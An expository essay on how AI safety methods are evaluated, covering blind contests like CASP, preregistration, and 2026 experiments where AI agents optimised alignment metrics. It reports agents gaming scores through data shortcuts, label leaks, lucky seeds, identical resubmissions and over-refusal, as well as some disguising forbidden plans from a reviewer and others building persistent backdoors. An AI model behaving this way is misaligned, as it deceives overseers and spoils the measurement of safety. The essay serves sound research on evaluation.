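In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that researchers had been reporting rapid progress before CASP, but that some apparent successes may have been "postdictions" of structures they already knew. In the first CASP, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random.

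In CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, laboratories give the organisers unpublished structures, and the organisers release only the sequences. Entrants submit their predictions before the structures become public, and independent assessors score them without knowing who made which. The main score, GDT-TS, is the average of the percentages of the protein's building blocks that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

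In 2020, an anonymous group's protein structure predictions looked so good that one assessor suggested the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. The group was Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years, so nobody could have known the answer. AlphaFold2's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure. This test was more convincing than a high score alone because the prediction had to be useful for a task its makers did not know about.

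The fixed deadline also protects against the winner's curse. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories at the most recent CASP. The team's system generates many candidate structures with several programs, then selects among them. It must select before anyone can compare the candidates with the answer, so lucky errors in the final score cannot influence its choice.

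Alignment research lacks several of the conditions that make CASP possible:

- **An independent answer.** Experiments reveal a protein's structure, and nobody has to plant it. Researchers usually know that a model has a hidden goal only if someone trained it to have one.
- **A supply of new cases.** Laboratories determine new structures for their own reasons, whereas alignment researchers have to build most of their test models.
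- **Equal access.** A sequence is enough to enter CASP. Many auditing methods need a model's weights or training data, which companies usually keep private.
- **A subject that does not react.** A protein's shape doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing a prediction. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Alignment researchers could still copy part of the design. One group could train models with and without hidden flaws, while other groups finalize their auditing tools before receiving the models. Assessors could then score the audit reports without knowing which tool produced each one. This would measure false alarms as well as successes, but the flaws would still be artificial.

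### Outside re-evaluation of safety methods

Outside teams have already shown that several published safety methods work less well than reported. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. In 2026, Cooney and colleagues reran another team's lie-detection work and found a threshold error that had inflated the results. A secret test set would not have prevented that error, since the code would have set the wrong threshold on any data.

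Outsiders can also have a stake in the result. Researchers who study attacks get a more striking paper if every defence fails, much as developers benefit when their own defence holds. The later comparisons that Buchka and colleagues counted came from people who had developed neither method, a stricter condition than being outside the original team. A re-evaluation is most convincing when its authors would have published either result.

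People who evaluate their own method do not always favour it. Several of the researchers who built the auditing tool Petri also worked on the AuditBench study with Sheshadri and colleagues, who reported that giving Petri's summaries to an AI investigator lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Petri's default scenarios, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and were not designed to cover every kind of flaw.

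### Preregistration

A team without outside evaluators can still fix its predictions in advance. Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, although Hu and Tang also preregistered experiments in 2026. His study of scaffolds shows why preregistration matters. He planned to vary his analytic choices, and an exploratory analysis covered 384 combinations of them. In 74.2% of these, a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first significantly improved safety. In the main analysis, the same scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 percentage points. A team that wanted to promote this scaffold could easily have found an analysis that supported it.

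Gringras had also decided beforehand to treat any effect within 2 points of zero as practically no effect. The 0.8-point drop was statistically significant but within this margin, so he could report it as negligible without choosing the margin to fit the result. Where a language model scored the responses, he first removed traces of the scaffold so that the judge couldn't favour one scaffold over another.

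He departed from the registered plan by adding one of the six models after registration and replacing the planned statistical model. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new questions, but its 600 questions also appeared in the main dataset, and he did not run the planned tests. He disclosed these changes, so readers can give less weight to the results they affect. Preregistration also did not prevent his original mistake of registering factual questions as a test of sycophancy.

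### What separation costs

The people who build a method often know best where it fails. One of Redwood's researchers defeated its injury classifier, and Chanin found serious faults in his own benchmark. Outside evaluators may also fail to use a method well. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator a tool that makes the audited model continue raw text, but the investigator never used it in two thirds of runs. The investigator's success rate stayed at about 35%. When the researchers added a second model to generate varied inputs for the tool, the rate rose to 58%. An evaluator who tested only the first version would have rejected a useful tool.

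A reasonable compromise is to let the builders configure their method and suggest ways to attack it, then have others choose and run the final test. The builders should freeze the method before they learn what the test contains. Their suggested attacks should be only part of the test, because they may not have thought of the most damaging ones.

Outside evaluation also takes time and access. Human auditors can play each blind game only once, and a contest every two years would miss many generations of language models. In *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that models available only through a company's interface are hard to compare fairly, partly because outsiders can't check whether the models were trained on the test data.

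A successful public contest creates a further problem, because a whole field begins to optimise for its score. Schwartz and colleagues call excessive attention to an imperfect benchmark the "leaderboard effect", and recommend limiting submissions. Such limits make it harder to overfit to the test items, as does the rule Blum and Hardt propose. But if the contest's judge misses harmful answers written as stories, new questions will not expose that flaw, and every entrant has a reason to produce such answers.

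The organisers can change the task before entrants specialise too much, but the new task may give less insight. CASP added three new challenges in its 16th round, when predicting the shape of single proteins was nearly a solved problem. In one, the organisers no longer told entrants how many copies of each protein a complex contained. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, report that the new challenges gave only limited insight, partly because few groups took part.

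## Experiments in which AI agents optimise alignment metrics

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) points out that people typically publish only their final successes, while automated runs also leave a record of what failed. When an AI agent does the research, software can record every version of a method, its score and often the agent's reasoning. Anyone with such a record can count the variants and test some of the mediocre ones on a measure that nobody optimised, which shows how far the score has diverged from what it was meant to measure.

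An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments by itself. In 2026, researchers gave such agents a metric to raise in two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and in three smaller runs at Arcadia Impact.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without copying its teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

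PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's test performance after learning from the weak model, "teacher" is the weak model's own performance, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If these accuracies are 75%, 60% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75. Because the teacher and ceiling are only 20 points apart, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

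Wen and colleagues' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which cost about $18,000. The agents had 800 hours of working time in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have had 112.

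The agents never saw the correct labels for the test data. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set essentially a validation set, so some of the 0.97 is probably due to selection.

To check the result, the researchers applied two of the best methods to other tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. These figures are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks, although retuning left some room to select settings that scored well.

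The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's own judgements was too simple, and they tried only one way.

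### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found several ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and whether that model's solutions were usually right.
- **Lucky seeds.** An agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the copy with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation of models.
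- **Leaks through the score.** Agents inferred some of the correct labels from the way the score changed when they altered their predictions.
- **Another route to the answer.** Agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and recorded whether it worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

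The shortcuts in the data are the hardest to guard against. Choosing the most common answer does not use the weak teacher, so a high PGR achieved that way does not measure supervision. Yet methods that relied on such patterns also did well on test questions from a different source, which the researchers had included to catch overfitting. A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. The agents therefore optimised their methods on the chat task, where the researchers had found less gaming, and the other two tasks served only as checks.

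### A stricter design for ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), tried to make the metrics harder to game. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, submitted it for scoring, and shared the result with the others on a forum and a leaderboard.

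Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents optimised the geometric mean of these values. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 60%, but the geometric mean is about 20%. If any benchmark stays at its baseline or gets worse, the method scores zero, so an agent cannot score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

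Several other safeguards protected the score:

- **A separate evaluator.** Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and received only scores. They knew the benchmarks' names and what each one measured, but did not see the test questions.
- **Frozen write-ups.** Before training, the agent described its method and the reasons for it in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result.
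- **Code monitors.** One monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or data from a larger model. Another checked that the write-up matched the code.
- **A hidden test.** The agents did not know which further benchmark would test their methods, and the operating system blocked them from reading it.
- **A capability check.** The evaluator rejected models whose general abilities had clearly declined.

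The frozen write-ups work like preregistration, since an agent cannot invent a rationale for a method after it succeeds. They do not reduce the selection effect, because the agents still tried roughly 150 methods for a typical failure and kept the best.

### Gains outside the optimised benchmarks

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

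Beating an untrained model is a fairly low standard, and some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the optimised ones. The hidden test for power seeking used other games from a benchmark that the agents had optimised, and the one for privacy used questions about a different regulation from the same collection. The hidden test for prompt injection was more demanding because it moved to a setting where the model uses tools.

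The Petri audits are stronger evidence because the researchers did not select anything by Petri score, although they used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. In each audit, one model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge throughout, so any blind spot it has could affect all ten results.

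The study's comparison with people is much less informative. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after a test. Anthropic announced that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, whereas the 20% is the average of six researchers' untested proposals. Anthropic also reported that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results for agents and people as directly comparable.

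### Optimising one benchmark instead of several

To find out whether the set of benchmarks mattered, the researchers had one team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. They then tested the winning method on three others.

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

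The researchers conclude from the first three results that the method was specific to one benchmark and did not address prompt injection in general. The fourth result, which appears only in a chart by Chen and colleagues, complicates this conclusion. InjecAgent was the main study's hidden test for prompt injection, and on that test the method would have looked very successful. Testing on a single hidden benchmark can therefore miss a failure to generalise. In this case, the researchers would have found the failure only by also testing on Tensor Trust, which comes from an online game.

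They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. On three scores that a team had not optimised, its winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

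That average understates any transfer to other jailbreaks, because one of the three scores was the share of harmless requests that the model answered. A method could resist more jailbreaks, refuse more harmless requests, and show no average change. But two of the three scores fell for each winner, so at least one jailbreak score got worse.

Optimising for StrongREJECT also rewarded needless refusals. Methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. Some models answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without the check, these models would have ranked higher on the leaderboard.

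### From the middle of the leaderboard to the top

Because the runs saved every method, Chen and colleagues could audit mediocre methods as well as the best ones. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked the methods that had passed the capability check with a score above zero, then ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods.

| Method's place in the ranking | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
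|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved most of the improvement. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. The lowest-ranked method on deception had improved on every optimised benchmark, but it did significantly worse in the audit than the untrained model.

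The researchers offer three possible explanations. The benchmarks may stop tracking what the audit measures once a method does well enough on them, which would be Goodharting. The small models may have been about as safe as 30 minutes of training could make them. Or each further gain in the audit may require a proportional increase in the benchmark score, in which case progress would slow but not stop.

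The prompt-injection result is weak evidence of Goodharting, because a score of 2.5 is close to the best possible score of 1. The deception result is more suggestive, since a score of 5.4 leaves plenty of room for improvement. But each method's deception score has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the winner's true score could be up to about 0.65 points better than the middle method's. Auditing 20 methods for each failure instead of four would make the results clearer, and the logs already contain the methods.

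A method in the middle of the leaderboard is still a product of the agents' search, and its rank doesn't measure how much of that search was needed to find it. The result therefore doesn't show that a team could have stopped halfway through a run.

### The capability check

The evaluator tested general ability with 300 knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

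This rule misses large declines. If a model succeeds on about 70% of 200 prompts, its interval extends about 6 points either way, so a trained model's score could fall by more than 12 points before the two intervals stopped overlapping. Chen and colleagues estimate that the rule misses drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. An ordinary test of the difference between two such scores would detect a drop of about 9 points, and comparing results prompt by prompt could detect even smaller drops.

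IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method passed. If training had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The ten runs share five base models and the same prompts, so the real odds are less extreme, but the pattern is still good evidence that the methods made models worse at following instructions. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K.

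Anthropic's announcement says that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". An early version of the study also says that they preserve general capability. The retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes them as "largely preserving" general capability, which is closer to the data.

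### Attempts flagged as cheating

After each run, a monitor read the agents' logs, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the attempts the monitor flagged. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 (2.4%) counted as cheating, some in more than one way. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

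The 2.4% figure includes only detected attempts, so the real rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models.

The number is also a poor measure of how much luck inflated the scores. Resubmitting one model 20 times is cheating under the study's rules. Submitting 20 slightly different models is ordinary research, but it will inflate the best score by about as much if the differences between the models hardly affect their performance.

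### Optimising the audit

In further runs, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise Petri scores for ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They added checks for incoherent text, recognition of the test, needless refusals and significant worsening on any of the ten behaviours.

On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 on a scale where 100 would be perfect, but it failed the check for needless refusals. The best accepted submission reached 21.61, so without this check the agents would have appeared to make more than twice as much progress. Needless refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

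Both winners only just passed the refusal check. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner cleared the limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Selection would tend to produce such narrow passes when refusing more raises the score and the check is noisy, because some of the highest-scoring submissions that pass will have done so by luck. A team could reduce the problem by retesting the winner's refusals on new conversations.

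The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison favours Sonnet 5, which chose its data by Petri score, while Anthropic needed the released model to behave well in many situations that Petri does not cover. Because these runs optimised the Petri score directly, Petri was no longer the fairly independent check it had been in the main experiments.

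### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's alignment team studied how agents behave during such research and how easily people can recognise that behaviour. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours, usually making a couple of hundred submissions, and a leaderboard ranked them by a held-out score. The team also used "check-ins", in which it copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition.

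The first task was to teach a model groups of arbitrary concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising the held-out score directly. A third had decided that this score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, because the competition counted only each agent's best score. The researcher missed this gaming despite knowing the task well, though it did not spoil the overall result.

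In the second run, agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make backdoors survive random fine-tuning. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. The team thinks the agents could pursue the task's intended goal because they could no longer raise the score.

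That interpretation is plausible, but three runs on different tasks cannot establish it. The backdoor task also had a clearer measure of success than the third task. And the agents kept optimising metrics, improving their methods against new ones. The run may show the value of replacing a metric once it stops distinguishing between methods, rather than the value of working without one.

The third task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had "parasitised" the AI safety community. Language models judged the drafts, and the same text could receive 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents soon noticed and began resubmitting identical drafts to try for a better score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring weights and supplied a draft by a human researcher, but each time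 the agents went back to resubmitting.

Resubmission works whenever a noisy judge's best score counts. Averaging the scores of identical drafts would remove the incentive.

A second run of this task, with a different Claude model and no interventions, led to the same behaviour. The team suggests that its own instructions may have contributed, because agents told to argue for a fixed conclusion may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable. The team's researcher also made the opposite mistake to the one in the first run, dismissing the second run as worthless when it contained some real work. After a restart, one agent had begun to collect and analyse posts from an online forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

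### What each design can establish

| Experiments | Check outside the optimised score | What they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study | Two methods applied to mathematics and code | Agents can find methods that transfer to some other tasks | How much of the 0.97 is selection, and whether the best method works on large models |
| Ten alignment failures | Hidden benchmarks and Petri audits | Optimising several benchmarks can make small models behave better in new scenarios | Whether the last part of the climb helped, and what the methods cost in general ability |
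| Arcadia Impact's runs | Check-ins and reading of the logs | Agents may game a noisy score, and a knowledgeable researcher can miss it | How common this is, and whether the metric or the task caused it |

None of these designs measures safety in real use. Chen and colleagues could use benchmarks to decide between methods only because people had already chosen benchmarks for the ten failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that judging what such results imply about a more capable system is a different kind of task, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect automated research to make errors harder to find even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, because optimising for human approval removes the errors reviewers would notice and leaves those they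 would miss.

This argument concerns future research programmes, and the experiments test only parts of it. The researcher's mistake in Arcadia Impact's first run fits the argument, but a single case does not show that reviewers miss more errors in automated work than in human work. To measure that, someone would have to plant known errors in both kinds of research and count how many of them reviewers find. Arcadia Impact plans a related test in which it will give agents a hidden research objective and check whether its oversight methods detect the effects.

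## Whether optimising an imperfect safety metric is productive

Every safety metric fails somewhere, but researchers still have to choose between methods. The case for hill-climbing on an imperfect metric rests on four premises:

- The metric tracks the purpose over the range of scores that a project can reach.
- Gains on the metric survive on held-out tests.
- Researchers notice when the metric is wrong and replace it.
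- Research without a metric drifts even further from its purpose.

The 2026 agent studies give some support for optimising imperfect safety metrics, since optimising several benchmarks made small models behave better in new scenarios. But those runs lasted days. Researchers in other parts of machine learning have kept optimising the same metrics for a decade or more, so those fields are a better place to look for failures that develop slowly.

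### Ten years on the same test images

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had tuned classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. If researchers had mostly been fitting classifiers to the old images, accuracy should have dropped most for the newest classifiers, because they came after the most tuning.

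Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, for example, one classifier went from 93.5% to 85.2% and a better one from 98.4% to 95.5%, so a lead of 4.9 points grew to 10.3. Across all the classifiers, the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

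A drop like this can come from overfitting to the old test images, a difference between the old and new images, or chance. Chance is too small to explain it, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about 1 point. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difference between the images. When they chose new ImageNet pictures that annotators had matched to the label about as often as the originals, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they chose the pictures that annotators had matched most often, it rose by 2.1 points. Both sets came from the same website and had correct labels.

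The steep line for CIFAR-10 makes the newer classifiers look better than they are, because a classifier near 100% has few points left to lose. Recht and colleagues sketch a model that allows for this, in which success depends on a classifier's skill minus an image's difficulty, measured on a normal curve. If the accuracies of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in their summary are converted to that scale, each falls by 0.42 to 0.47 standard deviations. The new images were therefore harder by about the same amount for old and new classifiers. This is still strong evidence against overfitting that grew over the years, though Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowered every classifier's performance by the same amount.

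Evidence from Kaggle's machine learning competitions also suggests that reusing test sets causes little overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited particular competitions in reporting that scores on reused test sets frequently showed significant overfitting. But according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of a substantial effect. The later study deserves more weight because it covered more competitions.

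### Why safety tests are more exposed

Researchers have proposed several reasons why so much reuse did so little damage, and most of them are weaker for safety tests.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score more on a small test than on a large one. Suppose a team tries 100 equally good variants that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The best score will overstate that variant's accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images, and by about 6 points on a safety test with 300 items. Deliberate exploitation follows a similar pattern. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the inflation that someone could achieve after i looks at a test of N items grows with √(i/N). For the same number of looks, that is about 13 times as large for 300 items as for 50,000.

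*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that the number of possible answers also affects overfitting. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, whereas on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it leaves 999 candidates.

The classifiers also resembled one another, and Recht and colleagues noticed that many made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity as a general explanation for why reusing a test set has caused little overfitting. A hundred versions of one linear probe would have the same protection against overfitting, but a leaderboard that mixes prompts, filters and fine-tuning probably has less because its entries differ more.

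Even in ordinary tuning, the protection is incomplete. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some overtuning in about 40% of the searches it examined.

The most important difference between ImageNet and a safety metric is that photographs, unlike attackers and language models, don't react to being tested. New test items built the same way as the originals would not reveal such reactions, so the ImageNet result supports optimising a safety metric only where real cases resemble the test items, as with needless refusals of everyday questions.

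If a change in how annotators choose pictures can move accuracy by 14 points, a claim that a model's harm rate is below 1% may not hold when the test is carefully rebuilt. A claim that one method beats another by a wide margin is more likely to hold.

### The case of small image perturbations

In 2013, researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Many papers on defences followed, and most used one kind of metric. In a common version, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the score is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly.

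Gilmer, Adams and colleagues compared these rules with real security problems in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Well over fifty recent papers used roughly the same rules, and many cited security as their motive. But Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case where an attacker needed the change to be undetectable. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The metric is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to see but usually changes many pixel values by far more than the limit.

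Gilmer and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that many of the defences raised the error rate on ordinary images. If a defence raises that rate from 5% to 10%, an attacker who submits unaltered images until one is misclassified will need 10 attempts on average instead of 20. They call this the "test set attack", and by this measure the defence has made the system less secure.

By 2018, three papers had shown that a combined 18 defences were weaker than reported. They could do so because the rules were precise, so any stronger attack within the limit refuted the published score. The field was much slower to question the rules than to correct the scores. Six years after Gilmer and colleagues' critique, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) still used CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit.

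Researchers raised the best accuracy of image classifiers under attack from 71% to 74%, when accuracy on unaltered images was already close to 100%. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. A small study they ran suggested that people also level off near 90%, because the attack sometimes alters a picture so much that its old label no longer fits. To score 100%, a classifier would have to keep calling a picture a horse after people had stopped seeing one. At 74%, the classifiers were still below the range where a higher score would clearly be a worse result, so the metric could still separate better methods from worse ones under its own rules.

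The decade produced useful methods for training classifiers on attacked images, proving that some classifiers resist every change within a limit, and testing defences with attacks designed against them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also argues that robustness measures a kind of progress separate from accuracy, since people find attacked images easy and machines do not. But there is little sign that the gains extended beyond such attacks. Recht and colleagues tested one robust classifier on their new CIFAR-10 images, and it did about as well as its accuracy on the original test set predicted, so its robustness had not helped it with ordinary changes in the data.

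Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even the small-perturbation problem largely unsolved. They think research on attacks against language models is in a worse state because nobody can define harm formally or list the permitted attacks. They acknowledge that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They still recommend narrower, formal problems for scientific work, reasoning that a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

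They defend the old metric by arguing that resisting small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. That is true of a system meant to withstand every attack. However, progress on a necessary condition may prevent no harm if attackers still have an easier route, which was Gilmer and colleagues' point about the stop sign. Narrow problems are more useful for learning how to measure robustness than for showing that a product has become safer.

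### Whether research drifts more without a metric

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks argues for a shared metric. Without one, he says, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and a few prominent people end up steering the field. Researchers get little feedback on a project until others react to the finished paper. People who design model architectures avoid these problems because they agree that better text prediction is progress, and in practice few of them game that metric.

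Marks proposes evaluating alignment auditing tools by how much they raise an AI investigator's success rate on a standard set of models with hidden flaws. He says the set would have to change as AI develops. It would also need naturally occurring flaws, or researchers might develop tools that work only on planted ones. When he wrote, his team had one high-quality test model for open-ended audits and had used it both to develop and to test its investigator.

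A critic replied in the comments that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. The critic argued that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and that uncertainty about what to work on is appropriate in a confusing field. Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, but whether his would be a good one remains in dispute. AuditBench later provided a set of this kind, but its scores depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaws.

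Neither side compares similar research programmes with and without a metric, so the premise that research drifts more without one is mostly untested. Google DeepMind's year of lowering reconstruction error shows that a clear metric doesn't prevent drift, but it doesn't show that the team would have done better without one.

Another commenter doubted that small gains matter in auditing. They argued that a given tool tends to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never, so moving from 50% to 60% is less valuable than finding a flaw that every other tool misses. If that is right, a team should spend less time improving its scores on existing test models and more time building harder ones, which takes a lot of work. Marks estimates that his team's first model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

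### Work that is harder to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" research, people can judge results mostly by a quantitative score. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as arguing about how a future system might fail, people can check claims only by thinking and debating. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental kinds, because people have a good record of judging work in biology and physics. Their record in philosophy and futurism is much weaker.

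A single project can involve all three kinds of research. Raising a benchmark score is number-go-up research, and finding out why the score rose is normal science. Deciding whether the benchmark is informative about a more capable model may be conceptual research.

An objection to Carlsmith shows how much can depend on thinking about what a metric measures. Two methods of measuring how fast the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters gave about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would only have confirmed its result. One method probably measured something else, but somebody had to think of that explanation. Similarly, a safety metric that measures the wrong thing can pass every held-out test. Carlsmith replies that once someone has suggested the explanation, an experiment can test it. This works for neurotransmitters and for some safety metrics, but only if a suitable experiment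 is possible before the answer matters.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that optimising an imperfect safety metric will be productive. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but in alignment a mistake might become clear only when a capable model does serious harm after release. Researchers therefore cannot count on correcting an overconfident safety assessment in time.

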